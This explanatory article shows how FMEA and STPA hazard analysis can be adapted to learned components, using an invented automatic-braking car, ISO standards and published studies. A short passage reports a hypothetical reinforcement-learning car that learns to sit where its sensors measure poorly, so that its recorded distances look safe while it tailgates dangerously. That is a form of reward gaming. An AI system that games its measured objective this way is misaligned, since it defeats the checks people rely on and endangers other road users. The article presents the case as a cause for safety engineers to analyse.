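# Adapting STPA and FMEA to Failures Caused by Learned Behaviour

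## How FMEA and STPA work

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are hazard analysis methods that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. An FMEA team goes through the parts of a product, or the steps in manufacturing it, and writes down how each can fail, why, and with what effect. An STPA team starts from the harm, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and looks for commands that would cause the harm.

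FMEA is much older than STPA. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, trace the name to a military standard of 1949. By 2019 FMEA was the most common risk analysis in the car industry, according to the Automotive Industry Action Group's handbook (AIAG, 2019). STPA grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, on accidents in systems full of software, and the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out its present form. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

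### A car that brakes for pedestrians

One example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians (all figures for it are invented). A camera behind the windscreen takes thirty pictures a second. A detector, which is a trained neural network, searches each picture and reports the position of any pedestrian it finds. A braking controller, which is ordinary software written by programmers, combines these reports with the car's speed and commands the brakes if a collision is less than two seconds away. A brake actuator, made up of an electric pump and a set of valves, then raises the pressure in the brake lines without the driver pressing the pedal. Becker and colleagues describe the same kind of pump in a conventional car with stability control. The driver can still brake harder or switch the function off.

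The detector is the only learned component here, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. It is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers collect pictures of streets, and people draw a box, called a label, around every pedestrian. A training program runs the network on a picture, measures how far its output is from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The trained network draws its own boxes and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the car ignores any box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer pedestrians but brake more often for shadows.

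Engineers then test the detector on the test set, which is made up of labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real pedestrians. Suppose the test set holds 10,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 100. Its recall is 99 per cent, but this is an average that depends on which pictures are in the test set. If only 200 of those pedestrians are walking in the dark and the detector misses 60 of them, its recall in the dark is 70 per cent. For drivers who meet half their pedestrians in the dark, the same detector with the same weights will miss about 15 per cent of pedestrians overall.

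This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. One defence is to state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate. For this car, that might be lit roads, no heavy snow, and speeds up to 60 km/h. A person or a system still has to keep the car within those conditions, and streets that meet them can still change, for instance when electric scooters arrive.

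### FMEA on the brake actuator

An FMEA team fills in a worksheet with a row for each combination of failure mode and cause. The team starts with a part's function, because a part can only fail at something it should do. The brake actuator's function, for example, is to raise the pressure in the brake lines to the commanded level within 0.2 seconds. A failure mode is a way of not performing that function. The actuator may build no pressure, build too little, or build it too slowly. It may also build pressure without a command, or hold it after the command has ended.

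For "no pressure", the effect is that the car fails to brake and hits the pedestrian unless the driver reacts in time. One cause is wear in the brushes, the small carbon blocks that carry current to the spinning part of the pump's motor. The team then notes the existing controls, which are the measures that already prevent the cause or would reveal it before the car goes on sale.

Three ratings follow, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect is. On the illustrative scale in ReliaMag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, 10 means a crash, fire or injury and 6 means a radio that does not work. Occurrence (O) is how likely the failure is, where 10 means more than one in two, 3 means one in 15,000, and 1 means less than one in 1.5 million. Detection (D) is how likely the existing controls are to catch the problem before it reaches a customer. This scale is reversed, so 1 means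 the controls will almost certainly catch it and 10 means there are no controls.

The reversal is easy to get wrong. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, rated a collision-avoidance system on five-point scales. They define 5 as the best detection when explaining the method, but use 4 for poor detection when discussing the worksheet.

The product of the ratings is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000:

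RPN = S × O × D

The complete row for the worn brushes looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Brake actuator (electric pump and valves) |
| Function | Raise brake-line pressure to the commanded level within 0.2 seconds |
| Failure mode | Builds no pressure on command |
| Effect | Car does not brake by itself; it may hit the pedestrian |
| Cause | Worn brushes in the pump motor |
| Existing controls | Prevention: brush type with a good record in an earlier model. Detection: endurance test on sample pumps before release |
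| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 4 |
| RPN | 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 |
| Action | Specify a motor without brushes, then rate the row again |

An RPN of 120 means little by itself. Firms have traditionally acted on RPNs above a cut-off, and ReliaMag gives both 100 and 125 as common ones, so this motor would get attention only at a firm using the lower one. If the team changes the motor, occurrence might fall to 2 and the RPN to 80. Severity stays at 10 because a brake failure is just as dangerous when it happens less often.

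The ratings also require an actual design to assess. Becker and colleagues listed functions, failure modes, effects and causes for their braking system but left out occurrence and detection because they were working at the concept stage and had no data for either.

An FMEA works upward from the parts of a system to the whole. For example, if worn brushes stop the motor, the pump builds no pressure and the car does not brake. Sulaman and colleagues give the general rule that the effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up.

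Their worksheet covers a car much like the one above and has 21 rows. A failure to switch from manual to automatic braking scores 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of 125, the joint highest. Wrong output from the radar and camera scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, near the bottom, and the cause listed is a software defect or a faulty device. No row lists the kind of cause a learned detector introduces, such as "too few pictures of people in the dark".

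The brush row belongs to a design FMEA, which examines the product as designed. A process FMEA examines the steps used to make it. ReliaMag gives an example from a bicycle factory. The step is "install brake pad in caliper", the failure mode is a pad fitted backwards, and the cause is that the pad looks the same from both sides. The ratings are 9, 4 and 4, for an RPN of 144. Adding a fixture that prevents the pad from being fitted backwards and a better brake test at the end of the line reduces the RPN to 9 × 1 × 2 = 18.

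Process FMEA also considers effects on a wider group. Under the rules in VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from the quality centre of the German car industry's association, severity covers effects on the maker's own plant, the plant that receives the part, and the end user. The process variant is appealing for learned components because training a detector is also a series of production steps.

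In June 2019 AIAG and the German association merged their manuals into one handbook. It divides the work into seven steps: planning and preparation, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation, and results documentation. It also drops the RPN, partly because very different risks can have the same RPN (10 × 2 × 5 and 2 × 5 × 10 both equal 100). Instead, it uses tables that give each combination of the three ratings an action priority of high, medium or low, with the most weight on severity.

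Severity alone does not determine priority, though. The reversed brake pad keeps its severity rating of 9 after the fix, but its priority drops from high to low. The engineering society SAE International also introduced action priorities in its 2021 standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*. The change has been slower outside the car industry, and ReliaMag reports that makers of aircraft and medical devices have largely kept their older approaches.

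### STPA on the same car

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. Older accounts list only two, identifying unsafe commands and finding their causes, and treat the rest as preparation. The US braking study and the collision-avoidance comparison both use the two-step numbering.

The team first agrees on the losses, the outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. The list can go well beyond injury. For a car, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, includes failure to get the passengers where they are going and loss of customer satisfaction. Two losses are enough here:

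- L-1: Death or serious injury.
- L-2: Damage to the car or to objects outside it.

From the losses the team works back to hazards. In STPA a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions:

- H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from pedestrians and other obstacles (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The car slows abruptly with no obstacle ahead (L-1, L-2).

H-2 counts as a hazard because in the worst case there is a lorry close behind, even though it harms nobody on an empty road. "The detector misses a pedestrian" does not belong on the list because it names a component, which makes it a possible cause of H-1. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components this early makes other causes easy to overlook, and they suggest no more than seven to ten hazards for a whole system.

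The second step is the control structure, a diagram with controllers above the things they control. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. For the braking car it comes to two main loops:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The car and the braking controller | Steer, accelerate, brake; switch automatic braking on or off | View of the road, dashboard lights |
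| Braking controller | The brake actuator | Brake, at a given pressure | Reports from camera and detector, wheel speed, brake pressure |

Each controller has a process model, its internal picture of what it controls and of the surroundings. The braking controller's process model has variables for whether a pedestrian is in the path, how far away the pedestrian is, and how fast the car is going. Analysts can use the process model to work out what feedback the controller needs. To stop for a pedestrian, the braking controller needs information that one is there, and in this car only the camera and the detector supply it. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists, so a command may still fail to arrive and feedback may still be false.

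In the third step the team takes each control action and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too short or too long a time. Leveson and Thomas state that these four types are provably complete. For the command Brake, one unsafe control action (UCA) of each type might read:

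| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The braking controller does not provide the Brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path less than 2 seconds ahead (H-1). |
| Given | UCA-2: The braking controller provides the Brake command when nothing is in the car's path (H-2). |
| Wrong timing or order | UCA-3: The braking controller provides the Brake command more than 0.3 seconds after a pedestrian in the car's path comes within 2 seconds of it (H-1). |
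| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The braking controller stops providing the Brake command while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian (H-1). |

Braking at too low a pressure would count under "given", because the command is given but is inadequate. Sulaman and colleagues analysed the equivalent command in their system and rated missing and late braking as catastrophic and needless braking as moderate.

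The wording follows a fixed five-part pattern. In UCA-1 the source is the braking controller, the type is "does not provide", the control action is Brake, the context is the pedestrian less than 2 seconds ahead, and the linked hazard is H-1. The context has to describe the real state of the world, so "when the controller wrongly registers an empty road" would be a mistake. That is a reason for the unsafe action and belongs in the last step.

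Turning the sentence round gives a safety constraint:

- C-1: The braking controller must provide the Brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path less than 2 seconds ahead (UCA-1).

Software that is proven to brake every time the detector reports a pedestrian could still violate C-1, because the constraint concerns actual pedestrians and the software only receives reports of them.

STPA does not assign probabilities. UCA-1 stays on the list even if the driver would nearly always brake in time, because analysts assume the worst case and safeguards may fail too.

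The last step identifies loss scenarios, which describe how a loss could occur. Some explain why a controller would issue an unsafe control action. The controller may have failed physically, its control algorithm may be wrong, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match reality.

Leveson and Thomas describe a mismatched process model in an aircraft's automatic brakes. The wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working. The brake controller then registers the aircraft as stationary and does not brake, although it is still rolling down the runway.

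In a parallel scenario for UCA-1, the controller would register an empty road because the detector missed a pedestrian who was wearing dark clothes at dusk. The handbook requires analysts to continue until they have explained why the feedback was inadequate. For a wheel-speed sensor, the explanation is usually a wet runway, a filter delay or a broken switch. Explaining a trained detector's failure requires examining its data and training, where the standard list of causes is much less useful.

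In other scenarios, the controller sends a correct command that isn't carried out properly. For example, the braking controller sends Brake, but the pump builds no pressure because the brushes in its motor are worn. STPA therefore includes the whole FMEA row as one loss scenario among many.

### Accidents in which no part fails

FMEA works upward from part failures, while STPA works downward from losses. This difference matters most for accidents in which every part meets its specification.

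The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which had to cut its descent engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal in the touchdown sensors. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas recount that the software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h. Thomas points out that the legs, the sensors and the computer had all performed exactly as designed. A team checking each one for failures would have found none. In STPA, this is a clear unsafe control action because the computer provides the engine shutdown command while the spacecraft is in the air.

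The braking car can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the specification allows the detector to miss a half-hidden pedestrian in one picture out of five, which seems harmless at thirty pictures a second, and the braking controller waits for five reports in a row to avoid braking for passing shadows. If the detector misses the pedestrian in every fifth picture, the controller never receives five reports in a row and the car does not brake, even though both components meet their specifications.

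An FMEA team could still catch this problem if someone thought to treat "stop for pedestrians" as a function of the whole car. Functional FMEA works at that level, and Becker and colleagues used it alongside STPA on the same brakes. But a part-by-part worksheet has no row for a problem that occurs while both parts are working, whereas an STPA team finds the problem as soon as it asks why UCA-1 would occur.

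## Assumptions that learned behaviour breaks

An FMEA worksheet suits the brake actuator because six things are true of it:

1. Someone has specified the function. The pump must reach the commanded pressure within 0.2 seconds.
2. A failure is a departure from that specification. A pump that takes 0.5 seconds has failed, and one that takes 0.1 has not.
3. The team can list the failure modes in advance. The five named earlier cover nearly everything that can go wrong with the pressure.
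4. The cause lies in the part while it runs, as with worn brushes.
5. Redundant parts fail independently. A second pump with its own motor will rarely wear out on the same day as the first.
6. Behaviour stays the same until someone changes the design. Wear is an exception, but an endurance test can measure it.

None of the six holds for the pedestrian detector.

### A specification made of examples

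The detector's function might read "report the position of every pedestrian". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the car industry's standard for electronic safety, accepts that engineers can state such a requirement in full and trace it to a hazard. Defining "pedestrian" is harder. The paper cites research on categorisation which suggests that rules capture everyday categories only partly, and that examples have to supply the rest. Rules can still help. For instance, a rule that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall lets a program discard any box that implies a taller one.

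The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the specification. They have to cover everything the rules leave out, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible picture. Safety then depends on the network responding smoothly to new pictures. If a picture falls between two training pictures, the output should fall between their labels, but some learning algorithms do this badly.

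Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ask what engineers can verify a system against when it has no explicit specification. Salay and colleagues point out that a good fit to the training set is not an independent check, because training produces that fit by construction. An FMEA team can still write "report every pedestrian" in the function column, but that entry does not specify whether the detector should report a person on a scooter or a child behind a glass door.

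### Harm without a malfunction

Engineers can instead set a numerical target, such as 99 per cent recall on the test set. The detector described earlier meets that target but misses 60 of the 200 people walking in the dark. Suppose the car hits one of those 60. The camera, computer and program all worked, the detector computed what it was trained to compute, and the miss is within the 1 per cent that the target allows. Nothing departed from the specification, so by the second assumption there was no failure.

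ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour, and a performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability that does so. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that activates the insufficiency. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

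In the pedestrian example, the insufficiency is low recall for dark figures on dark backgrounds, and the triggering condition is a person in a black coat stepping out at dusk. The accident requires both, and engineers can work on either. They can add night images to the training data or fit a better camera, or they can restrict automatic braking to lit roads.

Triggering conditions can be hard to guess. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road, varying its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. When the mannequin wore reflective strips, which are meant to make pedestrians easier to see, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down. Kidd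 and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle. Their trials establish a triggering condition but do not show whether training caused the failures.

In night tests by the American motoring organisation AAA (2025), pedestrian braking avoided 60 per cent of collisions in 2025, up from 0 per cent in 2019. But the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. A team relying on common sense would have listed black clothing as the danger and high-visibility clothing as the remedy.

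An insufficiency of specification contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes a finding by US accident investigators at the NTSB that the driving system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design ruled out emergency braking that could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. It relied on the operator, who had been looking down. The investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

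### Listing the ways to be wrong

Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing rules for failure analysis apply to learned components. In their view, faults in a learned component can only raise its error rate, which produces one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures also take that form.

That is correct at that level of generality, but it leaves the worksheet with a single row that doesn't show which inputs might cause the failure. Rows such as "misses a pedestrian under an umbrella" or "misses a pedestrian half hidden by a van" would be more useful, but nobody can list them all.

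Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, offer something between the single row and the endless list. They sort hazardous outputs by two questions. One is whether engineers would have expected such an output from their validation tests. The other is whether the output is accurate, meaning close to the correct answer or, for a system that learns by reward, the action that earns the most. Four hazard contribution modes result:

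| Mode | Example | How it becomes hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system measures the distance to a lane marking correctly | The marking is an old one that no longer applies, and the training data included no such markings |
| Expected with error | On an ordinary road, the same system places the lane edge too far away | Sensor errors, which the developers did not allow for, add up until the car leaves its lane |
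| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, a manoeuvre that earned a high reward in training | In a sudden head-on encounter the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, so the two may collide |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | Average results in validation were good and concealed this rare case |

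Unlike a failure mode, a hazard contribution mode always contributes to a hazard and need not involve a failure. Suppose the lane-keeping requirement allows an error of 20 cm, but the car starts to leave its lane at 15 cm (both figures are invented). An error of 17 cm meets the requirement but is dangerous. An analyst using FMEA would record no failure, while Smith and colleagues would class the output as "expected with error". They intend their modes for use alongside FMEA.

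The scheme can help a team choose safeguards. Better data and a better training objective can prevent many of the expected failure modes, whereas handling the unexpected ones depends more on monitoring during operation and on a fallback. But which modes count as expected depends on what a particular team anticipated, and Smith and colleagues concede that expected and unexpected modes share many causes. They give only illustrations and do not apply the scheme to a real system.

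### Causes in the data, the street and the optimisation

A pump's brushes wear out as it runs, but the detector's weights are the same on the day of the accident as on the day of release. An engineer who tests the detector after the crash will therefore find nothing broken. Three kinds of cause other than wear or breakage can explain the accident.

**Faults in training data and labels.** The National Academies list missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong class names among the errors that damage a detector. Suppose labellers working quickly on twilight pictures overlook people standing in front of dark hedges. The training program treats those people as background and adjusts the weights to lower their scores. The same labellers make the same mistake in the test set, so the test doesn't count these misses and measured recall is still 99 per cent. Later, a man in a dark coat steps off the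 kerb beside a hedge. The detector gives him a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so the car ignores the box. The braking controller's process model shows an empty road, the controller does not provide the Brake command (UCA-1), and the car hits him.

**Distribution shift.** The system can also fail when every label is right. Suppose the company records its training pictures in a southern city in summer and sells the car in a northern town. In November, people in the town wear long hooded coats and carry umbrellas, which hide the outline of the head and shoulders. Their scores fall below the threshold, so the process model again shows an empty road and the car hits someone.

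The National Academies distinguish three origins of such a shift. The training data may not cover the whole operational design domain. Engineers may have trained the model on simulated data that differ from reality. Or cases that were rare in training may become common, which is a problem because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to gain it on frequent ones. This last problem arises in medical imaging when a system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital with different patients.

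Smith and colleagues classify shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as with the hooded coats. In prior shift, how often each answer is the correct one changes, for instance when far more pictures contain a pedestrian. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes.

**Behaviour that emerges from optimisation.** A network can reduce its measured error by relying on patterns that no engineer had in mind. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Suppose most pedestrians in the car's training pictures are on striped crossings. The stripes help predict where a pedestrian is, so the network learns to rely on them. The labels are correct, and the test set has just as few people crossing elsewhere, so the test score is excellent. A woman then crosses between two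 junctions, where there are no stripes. The detector gives her too low a score, and the car does not brake. The effect is much the same as in Tempe, where the designers had left such pedestrians out of the design, except that here nobody made that decision.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, creates more opportunities for these effects. Salay and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that loses reward for driving too close to others. The penalty depends on the measured distance, so training can favour positions where the sensors measure badly. The car then follows other cars dangerously closely while its recorded distances look fine, and it hits one when the traffic stops. Salay and colleagues trace this to a fault in the reward function, which would put it within the scope of ordinary fault analysis. That is fair in hindsight, but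 the reward function looked sensible until training exposed the fault.

Engineers need to tell these causes apart because the remedies differ. New labels would fix the cause of the first accident but would not help the woman between the junctions. In her case, engineers need to test whether the score changes when they alter the background of a picture, as the National Academies recommend.

### Second detectors and new versions

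Adding a second pump protects against a worn motor, but adding a second copy of a detector does not protect against a missed pedestrian, because the same weights applied to the same image give the same score. Salay and colleagues recommend using recognisers built from different models and different training sets, and treating any disagreement as a possible failure. This helps when the two networks make different mistakes. But both training sets may consist of summer images, and a black coat against a black hedge has little contrast for any camera. If each network misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, the share missed by both could be 0.01 per cent if their mistakes are independent, or nearly 1 per cent if their mistakes almost always coincide.

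Combining different kinds of sensor is a better safeguard against poor contrast, but it does not prevent every error. The Tempe car had lidar, radar and cameras. It detected the pedestrian in good time but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path.

The sixth assumption breaks in two ways. First, the streets can change while the detector's weights stay fixed, making the detector less safe. The National Academies therefore call for a continuing cycle in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. Second, retraining can change behaviour that engineers meant to keep. Salay and colleagues explain that training can reach different solutions even on the same data, and that a small change in the data can produce a solution with a very different internal structure. Adding night pictures, for example, may raise recall in the dark but make the detector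 miss some children in daylight whom the old version found. No part of the earlier safety assessment therefore carries over automatically after retraining, whereas a mechanic who fits new brushes does not have to test the valves again.

### Strains on ISO 26262

Salay and colleagues identified five areas of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 that learned components affect. Two of these, failure analysis and the use of training sets as specifications, appear above. The others are the definition of a hazard, the use of learning for a whole system, and the software techniques that the standard requires.

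ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of "malfunctioning behaviour". Salay and colleagues object that this leaves out a driver who stops watching the road because the driver assistance seems more capable than it is. Nothing in the car has malfunctioned, and the driver's skills may also have faded through lack of practice. They recommend a wider definition that covers such interactions between driver and car. ISO 21448 later addressed part of the gap. It states that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that cause departures from it.

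Salay and colleagues object most strongly to end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 is written for systems made of components that engineers can examine separately. An end-to-end network has no such components, and any structure researchers find inside it may change when the network is retrained. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard not encourage the approach.

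Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software development techniques in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software, and about 40 per cent of the 34 make no sense for a learned component. One forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, but a neural network has no variable names. Others carry over unchanged, such as testing at boundary values, which does not depend on how the software works inside. Some need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, because nobody can read a network that way. The 40 per cent is a share of techniques, so it does not measure how much safety is lost. The rule about variable names exists to make code clear to a reader, and Salay and colleagues propose that the standard should require that clarity without prescribing how to achieve it.

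### What survives in STPA

STPA never depended on several of these assumptions. Leveson and Thomas criticise FMEA for assuming that components are independent and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. They also observe that failure probabilities require failures to be random, and that software and people do not fail randomly. STPA does not require independent components or failure probabilities, and it allows for accidents that happen without a failure.

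An analyst can therefore write UCA-1 without knowing anything about the detector's internals. The missing Brake command is unsafe whether the cause is a worn wire, a bad label or a hooded coat. Engineers can also check the whole car against the constraint derived from UCA-1, even though the detector has no complete specification.

The difficulty comes in the last step, the search for loss scenarios. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas gives three explanations for an inadequate control algorithm: programmers implemented the specified algorithm wrongly, the specified algorithm was flawed, or it became inadequate over time. All three assume that someone can state the algorithm. The handbook's prompts for sensors are broader and include one about conditions that nobody anticipated. An analyst can use that prompt to record that the detector misses people in hooded coats, but it doesn't help the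 analyst discover the problem.

STPA already copes with human controllers, who, like learned components, have no written decision rule. For human controllers, Leveson and Thomas look to training, procedures and past experience. In one of their scenarios, a flight crew leaves a faulty brake controller switched on because the operating procedures never told them to switch it off. The same approach can work for a learned component, whose training data are open to inspection. However, analysts know a good deal about how people go wrong, from their own experience and a century of accident reports, and have much less to draw on when a network treats painted stripes as part of a pedestrian.

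The problem grows when learning replaces the controller as well as the detector. The braking controller's process model has three variables, and an analyst can ask what happens when each is wrong. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, explain that a controller trained by reinforcement learning has its control logic spread across a neural network, so it is hard to isolate the reason for any one action. When situations and actions both vary continuously, analysing every combination at once would take far too much computation. *RL-STPA* keeps the losses and hazards of ordinary STPA but uses experiments to find causes, starting from statistical links between environmental conditions and unsafe actions instead of a stated decision rule.

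## Failure modes and guide words for learned perception

A pedestrian detector's failure modes have to describe wrong outputs, because it has no mechanical parts such as brushes or valves for an analyst to list. The simplest list consists of false negatives, where the detector does not report a real pedestrian, and false positives, where it reports a pedestrian who is not there.

These categories are too coarse for a safety analysis. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 60 km/h, about 17 metres a second. If the detector misses a pedestrian 100 metres ahead, the camera will take about 120 more pictures before the controller has to brake, two seconds from collision. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 10 metres, the car travels 3 metres while the pump builds pressure, brakes fully over the remaining 7, and still hits them at about 46 km/h. Both misses count as false negatives,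 and recall gives them equal weight.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a study of how perception errors become failures of the whole vehicle, calls an error Type I if it makes the situation look more dangerous than it is and Type II if it makes it look less dangerous. If the detector places a pedestrian at 30 metres who is really at 15, that is a Type II error, even though it detected the person. An error is safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the planner, the software that decides how the car should move. A phantom pedestrian in the next lane may change nothing, but one in the car's own lane can cause needless emergency braking (UCA-2). A Type II error can prevent braking that is needed (UCA-1). Analysts therefore need to know how the rest of the car will respond to a detector error to tell whether it matters.

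*A safety analysis method for perceptual components in automated driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) adapts FMEA to classifiers, which assign each object to a class such as "pedestrian" or "litter bin". The method is known as CFMEA. The effects of a wrong class depend on which classes are confused. If a classifier labels a pedestrian as a litter bin, the car may not allow for the person stepping off the kerb, while the opposite mistake may only cause needless braking. A worksheet could give each confusion its own row. Ten classes allow 90 confusions, which a team can work through, but the rows would not show how far away the object was or how long the mistake lasted.

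### Misperception patterns

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, include distance and duration in a formal definition. They represent the perception task as a function T from inputs, such as camera images, to outputs, such as sets of boxes. T(x) is the correct output for input x. The detector is another function, C, which approximates T. A frame (x, y) is one input together with one output. Four definitions follow:

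- A misperception is a frame in which y ≠ T(x).
- A frame misperception pattern gives, for each correct output, a set of wrong outputs that have something in common. The pattern FN20, for example, contains every output that misses an object within 20 metres of the car. If there is no object that close, the set is empty.
- A misperception pattern is a set of drives that contain misperceptions, where a drive is a sequence of moments. In the pattern 30FN20, FN20 occurs in at least 30 per cent of the moments.
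- A hazardous misperception pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. One such situation is waiting to turn left while another car approaches.

For example, when the braking car is travelling at 60 km/h, its controller should brake once a pedestrian is two seconds, or 33 metres, away. Full braking takes about 17 metres on a dry road, and the car travels another 3 metres while the pump builds pressure. That leaves about 13 metres to spare, which the car covers in slightly less time than the camera needs to take 23 pictures. If the controller brakes at the first report, the car stops just short of the pedestrian after 22 consecutive misses but not after 23. The hazardous pattern is therefore at least 23 consecutive misses, starting at the two-second point, with a pedestrian in the car's path.

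Recall does not capture this difference. Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 30 of 300 pictures, so both have a recall of 90 per cent. One misses every tenth picture, and the car stops in time. The other misses the 30 pictures after the two-second point, and the car hits the pedestrian.

Salay and colleagues analysed a real detector, PointPillars, which finds objects in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In their scenario, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The lidar produces ten frames a second. A tracker, ordinary software that follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, would cause a crash. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped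 car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times.

They then measured how often the detector missed a car ahead in recordings from Karlsruhe, and calculated the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, the longest possible approach:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on chance of at least 14 misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

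Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the combined bound, although they make up at most 4.3 per cent of scenes and the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. This is because the sample has only 67 crowded frames, so the true miss rate in them could be much higher than the measured one. Collecting more crowded frames may therefore be the easiest way to lower the bound.

The last row of the table also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept this for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss makes further misses likely. If each car were instead either detected in every frame or missed in every frame, the chance of at least 14 misses in ordinary scenes could be as high as 6.7 per cent, nearly 6,000 times the figure in the table.

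The pattern depends on the car's speed, brakes and tracker, so it still applies after engineers retrain the detector, though they need to measure the miss rates again. They also need evidence that the pattern includes every dangerous sequence, and Salay and colleagues suggest CFMEA as one way to get it.

### Working backwards from the crash

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends these patterns from perception to an automated car's whole software chain. STEAM is a model of how errors lead to harm, and MoSAFE is a procedure for applying it. Both build on ISO 21448, which includes the concepts of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions but has no concept for a series of errors that is dangerous even though no single error in it is.

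STEAM adds two kinds of pattern. A hazardous behaviour pattern describes how far, and for how long, the vehicle must depart from its intended behaviour to cause harm. A hazardous error pattern does the same for the output of one module. Errors can pass from perception to prediction to planning, but only perception's output can be compared with a correct answer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count leaving out a likely future, such as another car turning, as a prediction error. They judge a plan by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired policy.

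STEAM also separates the conditions that affect the sensors from those that affect the harm. An obstacle's colour can affect whether a camera-based detector finds it, but not whether the car would crash into it. Road friction affects the crash but not the camera image, and the obstacle's presence affects both. Analysts can therefore ignore colour when they assess how dangerous an interruption in braking would be, and add it when they study the detector.

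MoSAFE starts with the vehicle's intended behaviour. Analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to that behaviour, then put the resulting deviations into a simple mathematical model of the car. In the speed-control case, a car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) has to stop behind a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Normally it brakes gently for 15 seconds and stops 5 metres short. The deviation is "no braking" for part of that time, after which the car can brake harder to compensate, at up to 8 metres per second squared.

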